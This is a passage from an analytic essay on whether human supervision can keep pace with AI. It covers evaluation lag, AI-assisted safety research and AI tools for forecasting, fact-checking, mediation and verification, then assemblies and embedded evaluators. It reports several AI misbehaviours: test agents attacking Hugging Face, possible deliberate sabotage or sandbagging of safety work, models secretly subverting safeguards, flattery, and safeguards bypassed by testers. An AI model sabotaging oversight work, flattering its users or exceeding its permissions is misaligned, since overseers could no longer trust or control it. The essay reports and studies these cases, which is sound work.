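Nobody publishes a time horizon for supervision, so the evidence about it is indirect. One measure of effort is the number of workweeks OpenAI researchers devoted to safety and alignment, which rose by 77% from January to September 2026. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold a year. The figure covers only one company, and growth picked up after a serious incident, so it may not last. More workweeks also don't guarantee that people can supervise more capable systems.

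Evaluations arrive late even when the evaluators have unusual access. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed the models the company had on July 15th. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5th, 16 weeks after that date. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from the November report that Anthropic also seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

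Legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law came into force in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed a year later. The rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In the 40 months from August 2024 to December 2027, a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow about a thousandfold, and one that doubled every seven months about fiftyfold.

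This comparison is somewhat unfair to the law, because a duty to provide effective oversight, unlike a fixed list of dangerous abilities, doesn't become obsolete with each new model. Governments with the necessary powers can also act quickly, as the American order to Anthropic with its 90-minute deadline showed, but they are much slower at building the expertise to know when such an order is justified.

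Supervision also depends on how quickly people can work out what happened in an incident. From July 11th to 13th 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16th. On July 20th, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. That was very quick for an institution, but it still took longer than the attack itself, which lasted three days. OpenAI and two outside groups published their analyses on August 26th.

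### Whether AI labour can speed up supervision

People would have a better chance of keeping up if AI systems did much of the supervising. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use sufficiently safe AI systems to improve the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve those factors further. AI already labels the inner workings of models, monitors their written reasoning and searches experiments for signs of deception. In future it might run whole research projects on how to control AI. The safety loop must either outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it.

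If AI labour sped up capability and supervision equally, supervision would lose its lead sooner. In the earlier example, capability doubles three times a year and supervision doubles once. If both grew twice as fast, the tenfold lead would last 10 months instead of 1.7 years. To keep the lead permanently, supervision would have to grow three times as fast as in the example if capability kept its old pace, or six times as fast if capability's growth rate also doubled.

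Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but still cannot disempower humanity. If developers can hold back for only a limited time, this would be a good stage to do it, because AI could do safety research during that time. He is not sure that such a stage exists, or that developers would stay in it for long. He also notes that a company deserves suspicion if it races towards the danger and promises to stop at the last moment. Holding back earlier could make it easier to do so again, since governments and companies would have had practice.

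Relying on AI to help with safety research faces three main objections. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. AI systems that seek power might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. And systems capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to solve much of the safety problem before they could safely use that help.

AI work is already difficult to evaluate in practice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. Sabotage would be harder to detect than honest mistakes, since a saboteur would choose errors that reviewers are likely to miss. Chan and colleagues' planted-sabotage tests could measure this danger,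 provided the tests resemble real work.

Some critics deny that advances in AI feed back into safety research the way they feed back into capability research. They argue that a more capable model directly helps its developer build the next one, and that the developer has strong commercial reasons to use it that way. No comparable incentive directs the gains towards safety, so each advance might widen the gap between capability and safety. On this view, safety research would have a chance to catch up only if capability research stopped.

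According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Much safety research is of the second kind. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety is harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful, which supports the critics because designing evaluations is a central part of supervision.

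Agents are better at some other supervisory work. At OpenAI, their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This is only modest evidence for a safety loop, because noticing that a training run has crashed is much easier than noticing that a model has acquired a dangerous goal. But it does suggest AI can take over routine monitoring and leave people more time for judgement. Their employers would decide whether to use that time for oversight or for building the next model faster.

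Another possibility is to enhance human abilities. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, have proposed halting AI development until humans with enhanced intelligence can work on the problem. Carlsmith discusses brain implants, biological changes and the emulation of whole brains on computers. Enhanced people would start with human motives, which might make them easier to trust than AI. But he warns against relying on this, because people feel safe around one another partly due to the fact that no individual can overpower everyone else, and a greatly enhanced person might be able to. Some of these technologies would also take a long time to develop, and AI development would have to be restrained in the meantime.

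Carlsmith points out that restraint also holds back the safety loop, because if developers stop building more capable systems, safety researchers don't get more capable assistants. The researchers would have to extend the safety range with the AI they already had, and the next increase in capability would become safe only once that work was finished and checked.

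## Tools for shared forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation

The AI systems that developers already have could also help people judge, argue and bargain better. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for building such tools early. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of advanced AI. Some of the tools would help people foresee problems or act together, and others would tackle one specific danger, for example by detecting the spread of a new virus.

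Companies will probably build the profitable tools anyway, so the argument for working on them now is mostly about timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that bringing a tool forward by a few months could matter a great deal while AI is improving so fast. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a tool that arrives six months earlier arrives when AI can only do tasks about a third as long. They suggest collecting examples of bad decisions as training data, writing tests for skills such as negotiation, reserving computing power for helpful projects, and making products that institutions will want to use. Anyone can start on this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require many developers to agree. Better applications could speed up AI in general by attracting money and users, though this is less of a concern for tools that run on existing models.

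Forethought has since published a series of designs, which Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) brings together. These are the main kinds:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Likely early users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting assistant | A question in ordinary language | Probabilities, with reasons | Governments and companies |
| Reliability tracker | Someone's past public statements | Scores for their facts, predictions and promises | Investors, journalists and researchers |
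| Context notes | A post, proposed notes and readers' ratings | A short correction with sources | Users of social media |
| Group facilitator | Private conversations with 3 to 300 people | A summary of the disagreement and a proposal | Organisations and online communities |
| Negotiating delegate | Each side's wishes and limits | A deal for both sides to consider | Businesses |
| Confidential auditor | One side's secret records and the other side's questions | A report that answers only those questions | Law and auditing firms |

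### Forecasts for public decisions

An official might ask a forecasting assistant how good British AI will be in two years. That question is too vague for an answer to be scored, so the assistant described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) would first turn it into several precise ones. It would then look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent news and return probabilities, with a warning where its record is weak. The best AI teams are now about level with the best human teams on short-term questions, so a ministry could get better forecasts than most officials produce themselves. This helps on the ability reading, but mostly by raising ordinary officials towards the level of the best forecasters, which AI systems have also reached.

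A related tool would simulate a policy in hundreds of scenarios and report what tended to go wrong. Forethought admits that nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until then, and that a bias in the program that decides what happens next would affect every scenario.

Governments could also use prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 30p, the price implies a roughly 30% chance of the event. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using these markets to guide policy. Voters would choose the goals, and traders would bet on which policies would achieve them. In 2003 the US Defense Department dropped a planned market on events in the Middle East after senators objected to betting on terrorism. The British government had more success in 2020 with Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform on which officials compete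 to be accurate rather than to win money. About 1,300 officials made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year. This shows that officials will take part, but not that the forecasts improved ministers' decisions.

Even an accurate prediction market can mislead a government about the effects of its own policy. Suppose half of all new AI models are dangerous. A dangerous model leads to a serious cyberattack 20% of the time, or 10% if the government restricts it. A harmless one does so 2% of the time, or 1% if restricted. Officials can usually tell the two apart, so they restrict 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Traders who know these figures but can't tell whether a particular model is dangerous will put the chance of an attack at 9.1% if the government restricts it and 3.8% if it doesn't. Restriction halves the risk, but it seems to more than double it because the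 models the government restricts are mostly dangerous ones. Deciding a few cases by lottery would solve this, but a government could hardly leave a dangerous model unrestricted on that basis.

People with a stake in the decision might also trade to move the price. The usual reply is that other traders can profit by correcting it. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson and colleagues published in 2006, traders with an incentive to push the price up did not make it less accurate. This protection is weaker in a market with few traders. Forethought also warns that users may trust AI forecasts too much, and that those who can afford the most computing power may use their better forecasts to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

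### Track records of sources

Commentators who make bold, wrong predictions rarely suffer for it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a browser tool that collects a public figure's past statements and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did. Readers could see, for instance, that an executive is reliable about finance but overpromises about new products.

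A tool that scores sources on accuracy needs many checked claims from each one to be useful. With 100 claims each, it is hard to tell a source that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, because chance alone produces gaps of that size fairly often. With 300 each, the difference is usually clear. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

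Early prototypes of reliability tracking exist, but nobody has shown that they make public figures more honest or readers better informed. People could improve their scores by saying only obvious things or by deleting old mistakes, so Forethought would also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. Unreliable people would have reason to attack the tool, sue its makers or set up a rival that rates them more favourably. Publishing the method and letting readers inspect each judgement would help, although few would do so. Reliability tracking could improve performance on the ability reading by showing groups whose evidence deserves weight, but this benefit is still unproven.

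### How Community Notes rewards agreement between opponents

Community Notes, which lets volunteers on the social network X add short corrections to misleading posts, has a much longer record. Contributors write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first X showed a note if a large enough share of raters liked it. Contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side, so a large faction could get its notes shown without convincing anyone else. In February 2022 X switched to the bridging algorithm described in *Birdwatch* (2022), which selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another.

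The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating on the platform, i_u is the rater's general leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. The algorithm picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from the ratings, without political labels, and places two people far apart if they keep rating the same notes differently. X shows a note if i_n is high enough, typically above 0.40.

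Suppose μ is 0.4, i_u is 0 for everyone, and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. A hundred raters at −1 find a note helpful and ten raters at +1 do not. Leaving out the penalty, a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.1 fit these ratings, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at −1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at +1. About 91% of raters like this note, but X doesn't show it because the note's slant explains most of its support. A second note, which 85% of the raters at each viewpoint find helpful, has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.45, so X shows it.

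The rule is deliberately strict because *Birdwatch* prioritizes keeping bad notes out over showing every good one. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. It also finds that coordinated raters could get some weak notes approved, and X has since introduced countermeasures.

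*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X measures disagreement on a single scale to avoid finding false patterns in too little data. A note could therefore appeal to both left and right even if most doctors, for example, think it is wrong.

### What Community Notes has changed

The new rule may have changed how contributors behave as well as which notes appear. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but contributors split less cleanly into two hostile camps (a measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65). Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of the later notes higher scores on average (28.8 against 15.5), but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. X was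 also gaining contributors at the time, so the algorithm may not be the only cause.

Estimates of Community Notes' effect on misinformation vary widely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cites studies in which a note reduced further reposts by 46% or the spread of misleading posts by 62%. It also cites a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that the researchers behind one of the large estimates found no effect on engagement with misinformation in another analysis. Both findings can be true if notes work on the posts that get them but reach too few posts too late.

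Notes prevent fewer reposts when they appear late. Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, and that only about 13% of the posts for which someone has written a note ever show one. Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving every six hours, only about 5% remain when the average note appears. Cutting those by 46% would prevent about 2% of all reposts. The same cut from a note that appeared after three hours would prevent about a third. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also found that early notes reduce reposts more.

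Community Notes modestly supports the ability reading, because it shows that a well-designed rule can get useful judgements from a divided crowd when the question is whether a post is misleading. It gives people no power over an AI system, so it contributes to the oversight reading only indirectly, by making the public better informed.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI accounts to propose notes, while people still rate the notes to decide which appear. Soon after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight such accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes shown each day. In June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's own team produced 52% of the notes shown. According to Miller and colleagues, the daily number of notes shown has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. Their system was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where both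 it and someone else wrote one. On 30% of the posts with a helpful note, only people had proposed notes.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average, by about ten percentage points in the centre and by less towards the extremes, especially on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI could start only after users had flagged a post. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human ones.

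These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. As in the persuasion experiments, a false claim may convince raters as easily as a true one, and X trains its AI writer on what raters liked in the past. The writer could learn to appeal to raters' assumptions and cite sources that look credible. The accuracy of the COVID-19 notes suggests that notes approved across camps tended to be accurate in the past, but those notes predate the AI writers.

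Another objection is about who runs the machines. Indicator, a publication about online deception, complains that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers is gaining power over a project meant for the community. It also reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025. Miller and colleagues answer that raters keep the final say, that the writer's code is public, and that its notes follow the same rules as everyone else's. These safeguards protect well against bad notes but less well against missing ones, because raters can't approve a correction that nobody proposes, and the owner of the network now also runs the largest source of corrections on it.

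Forethought would like to extend such notes to the whole internet, at a cost of roughly 1 to 10 cents per post-length text. AI classifiers would predict which notes readers will find helpful, so notes could appear before enough people had rated them. This would remove most of the delay, but the first readers would see notes that no person had yet rated.

### Drafting statements that a group can accept

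AI can also help a group find out what it agrees on. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting method that gives a result even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote and ranked new versions.

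The tests involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The human mediators were ordinary participants offered a bonus for doing well, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than professional mediators. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly.

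Later work has tried similar methods in less artificial settings. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a dialogue among 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. One ranking rule it discusses scores a statement by its support in the group that supports it least, so a statement with 75% support in one group and 70% in the other beats one with 95% and 40%. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the final statements. But the participants all already worked for peace, so agreement between the two populations would be far harder to reach. De and colleagues (2025) used a language model to merge competing Community Notes into one, and recruited readers preferred the merged note to the best existing note about three times out of four.

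Forethought's facilitator would go further by interviewing people privately and identifying whose knowledge could change the group's view. Participants could lie to it or hide instructions to the model in their answers, so Forethought recommends letting everyone see how it reached its summary. Whoever runs the facilitator would also have great influence, because a group that chooses among an AI's drafts may never consider what the drafts leave out. For the ability reading, mediation helps a group move from knowing what is right to agreeing on it, but the eight-point gain is modest. Members can also all agree on a statement that is wrong.

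### Conversational swarms

Rosenberg's "collective superintelligence" depends on software from his company, Unanimous AI, that lets a large group hold one conversation. The software splits people into chat rooms of about five. An AI agent in each room picks out the main arguments and passes them to the agent in another room, which presents them there as if it were a member. Good ideas can then spread through the whole group without hundreds of people trying to talk at once.

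In a 2024 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, individuals got 45.6% of the questions right on a standard test of completing visual patterns, while groups of about 35 using the software got 80.5%. The company converts the groups' score to an IQ of 128, in the 97th percentile. About one person in 33 scores that high, so a random group of 35 would contain one on average. The groups therefore did about as well as their best member might have done alone. That is still an achievement, since groups often fail to recognise who is right, but it is far from superintelligence.

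Some of the gain may also come from pooling 35 opinions, which needs no conversation. In another of the company's experiments, about 240 people estimated the number of sweets in a jar, and the average individual was wrong by 55%. The average of their separate estimates was wrong by 25%. After a conversation with the software, the group's estimate was wrong by 12%. But this was only one question, so luck could explain the difference.

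All these figures come from the developer, and outside researchers have often failed to reproduce earlier findings about collective intelligence. The tests also used puzzles with a correct answer, whereas most decisions about AI mix facts with values. The agents add a risk too, because passing arguments between rooms makes people's errors more alike, and a biased summary could mislead every room at once. If independent teams confirmed the results, the software would help on the ability reading by making better use of a group's existing members.

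### Negotiating and verifying agreements

Two sides sometimes miss a deal that both would accept because neither wants to reveal its limits. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a design in which each side tells an AI delegate what it wants, and a neutral AI mediator searches for deals without disclosing either side's secrets. Each delegate returns with a proposal and an explanation of what its side would give up by asking for more. However, Forethought notes that, for mathematical reasons, any system that finds most of the good deals will sometimes reward people for misstating their position.

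Simple negotiation tools already work in business. Walmart tried a chatbot that negotiated terms with smaller suppliers, and it reached agreement with 64% of them in an average of 11 days, according to a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review. In 2025 Vaccaro and colleagues reported on a competition in which entrants' AI agents held over 180,000 negotiations. Agents that behaved warmly did better, as human negotiators often do. ARIA is a British public agency that funds speculative research. In its *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, a researcher says that agents can now negotiate, carry out and enforce agreements from start to finish. None of this shows that AI agents could settle a dispute between states.

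Flattery from AI assistants would do particular harm in negotiation. Suppose one company sues another for £100,000 with a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side £10,000. With honest advice, the claimant would accept anything above £40,000 and the defendant would pay up to £60,000, so they can settle. If each side's assistant tells it that it has a 70% chance of winning, the claimant demands at least £60,000 and the defendant offers at most £40,000, so they go to court and spend a combined £20,000 that a settlement would have saved. A commenter on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* calls flattery probably the biggest barrier to using models as personal advisers, with factual errors second.

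Forethought proposes testing models for such faults, for example by asking about the same dispute from each side and comparing the answers. When a reader asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, Forethought replied that developers would partly find out as they went along and correct problems by updating the models or changing their instructions. That may be enough for a scheduling tool, but a biased adviser in an arms negotiation could do damage before anyone noticed. The tests would also be useful under the oversight reading, because they measure one way a model misleads the people who supervise it.

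Forethought's confidential auditor, a proposed AI system, could also help check whether a deal is being kept. It would read a company's or state's secret records, answer questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the records. Special hardware can already run a program in isolation from the computer's owner and prove to outsiders which program ran, although researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware. The auditor would still need complete records, and Forethought thinks the most useful versions may need to be more reliable than today's systems.

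The auditor would not have to catch every violation. Take the repeated arms race between two states, with the same scores as before. If a secret violation comes to light with probability q in each round, and the game continues with probability d, holding back pays as long as

q ≥ (1 − d)/d

If there is a 90% chance of another round, catching one cheat in nine is enough to deter cheating. At 60%, the auditor must catch two in three, and below 50% even perfect detection is not enough. Verification could therefore help rivals a great deal in a long, gradual contest, but not if they expect the next AI system to decide it.

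This makes verification the most important of these tools for the margin reading, since each developer will want to check that the others are also staying within the limit. On present evidence, it has contributed almost nothing, because nobody has tested an AI auditor on an agreement of this kind. Britain is paying for some of the early work through ARIA, which plans to fund tools that help AI agents deal with each other securely, with an open contest to test them.

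Easier coordination also helps people who should not coordinate, and Forethought gives the examples of criminal gangs, companies that fix prices and officials who plot a coup. Collusion may not need a human plan, since Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Forethought replies that somebody will build these tools anyway, that better coordination also helps everyone else to resist, and that developers can choose safer versions, such as facilitation in the open. The second reply is the weakest, because a few insiders can usually organise faster than the public. The choice between open and secret tools matters more, although confidential negotiation is useful because it is secret.

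Forethought thinks these tools could also, by default, help wealthy users most while cooperation across whole societies lags. Companies will buy tools that save money, but governments and diplomats are slower to adopt them, and the best systems may be expensive to run. Forethought proposes starting with small decisions, such as setting a meeting's agenda, and running AI arbitration alongside ordinary arbitration to compare the results before anyone relies on the AI.

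### The comparison with the internet

People once had similar hopes for the internet. A commenter on Douglas's essay wrote that, in 1980, they would have expected the internet to help coordination and sensible decision-making far more than a language model like Claude 4 would. The internet made things both better and worse, and the commenter expects people promoting helpful uses of AI to have about as much influence as internet activists had.

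Research on the internet's effects supports the mixed verdict. In 2018 Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the American midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised and they were slightly happier. A 2023 review of 496 studies by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that digital media tended to increase political participation and knowledge, but also to reduce trust and increase polarisation.

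Another commenter blames a change in what companies measured. The commenter says the early internet was surprisingly cooperative until social networks began to maximise the time people spent on them and discovered that anger kept people there. Language models may be at the same early stage, and the commenter sees signs of trouble in models that already lie, cheat or flatter.

Douglas agrees that today's models will by default make things both better and worse, but he sees advantages that AI has over the internet. The danger from AI is more obvious, and the heads of AI companies worry about causing extinction, while the heads of social networks never had that kind of worry about their products. A few companies control the technology, which may make it easier to steer. Much of the benefit depends on helping a small number of powerful people understand their situation and coordinate, which is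 easier than changing the habits of billions.

The last of these advantages is the most convincing, because a forecasting assistant could help a minister even if the public never used it. Concentrated control could help or harm, since the companies that could steer the tools towards honesty could also steer them towards their own interests. Worried executives have also faced the same competition as everyone else. If a company earns more when people keep talking to its assistant, it has a reason to make the assistant flattering, just as social networks had a reason to make people angry.

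## Public bodies and assemblies that decide about AI

A forecasting assistant or an AI auditor is useful only if someone with authority acts on its results. Under the oversight reading, this must be a body that can inspect an AI company and stop a system. Under the margin reading, the body must also decide how far AI capability may advance. How well it can do either job depends on who its members are, what it can see, what it can stop and how fast it can act.

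### Online dialogues and the Polis method

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that tries out new ways of governing technology, looks for processes that keep progress, safety and public participation together. It thinks that in most debates about powerful technologies, each side wrongly assumes society must give up one of the three to keep the other two. It also considers voting and political representation too crude a way for developers to learn what people want.

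In 2023 CIP and Anthropic used Polis, a free software tool, to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Polis shows participants one short statement at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to one another, which prevents quarrels.

Polis records the votes as 1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places everyone on a flat map along those directions, so that people who vote alike are close together. To divide people into groups, the software picks a few provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

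Like the Community Notes algorithm, Polis looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. If *n* members of a group voted on a statement and *a* of them agreed, the software estimates the group's support as (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added numbers keep a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. In this example, one group has 80 members and the other has 20:

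| | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement 2 ranks higher although fewer people agree with it, because the smaller group rejects Statement 1.

The Americans wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the values they agreed on matched those in Anthropic's "constitution", the list of principles the company uses in training. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version and did equally well at language and mathematics. In 2024 the company took a principle on respect for disability rights from this project and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The assembly therefore changed a leading model by only one principle,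 and Anthropic chose the question and which answers to adopt.

Taiwan has used Polis for longer. In 2015 a volunteer project called vTaiwan asked the public how the government should regulate Uber. Participants split into one group that favoured the company and another that favoured the taxi drivers, but both supported insurance and fair rules for everyone. The following year the government created a new class of app-based taxis with licensed drivers. By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and about four in five had led to some government action. That figure overstates the method's success, since vTaiwan took up an issue only if the responsible ministry agreed to take part.

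A later Taiwanese consultation, using different software, dealt directly with AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated videos of celebrities. About 450 of the volunteers then discussed the problem online in small groups. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for fraud, and parliament passed a law along these lines in July. Four months is fast for a legislature, but the government already wanted to act against the fraud, so the consultation probably influenced the law's content more than the decision to legislate.

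CIP also runs Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions about AI online. It has reported that participants trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. A government could use this finding to judge how readily people may defer to AI. However, the participants see only what the organisers show them, and nobody has promised to follow their advice.

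### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Sixty people met over three weekends and produced nine messages for politicians. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the assembly had finished, so the assembly could affect only how governments applied the law.

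Sixty people are also too few to show what a country thinks. If Belgians were evenly split on a proposal, anywhere from 37% to 63% of a random panel of 60 could easily be in favour. The better argument for an assembly is that its members have time to learn and no career to protect.

The main objection to assemblies is that they only give advice. Ireland addressed this by linking an assembly to a binding referendum. The assembly's 99 citizens began to discuss abortion in November 2016 and recommended changing the constitution, and 66% of voters agreed in May 2018. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months, so an assembly this slow could not judge each new model.

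An assembly could instead decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Carlsmith's safety range depends on this choice, and knowing how a model works doesn't settle it. Citizens might decide, for example, that no company may build a system that could shut down the power grid unless the chance of losing control of the system is below some limit. Faster bodies would then apply the limit to each model. It is unclear whether anyone could measure that probability.

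### State institutes

Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, with £100 million and a staff that includes former researchers from AI companies. It can test models before release and report dangers to ministers within weeks, but it depends on developers agreeing to share their models and has no power to block a release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet given it the early access they had seemed to promise at a summit the previous year. By the end of 2024 it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

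The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows what technical staff can add. The institute's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. This took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A minister could learn from this that safeguards had improved but could still be bypassed, facts that few officials could have established without such a team.

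### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release, but a model running inside the company can do harm long before that, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal them.

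Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already tried a version of this when they let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Much of the argument since September has been about what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as October 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports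 that the six team members have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16th. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them a pilot, and their terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
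| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only this run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves employees for interviews in advance |
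| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential.

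Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of the promise Altman made in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read employees' Slack messages, and that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to expand their access.

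Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account.

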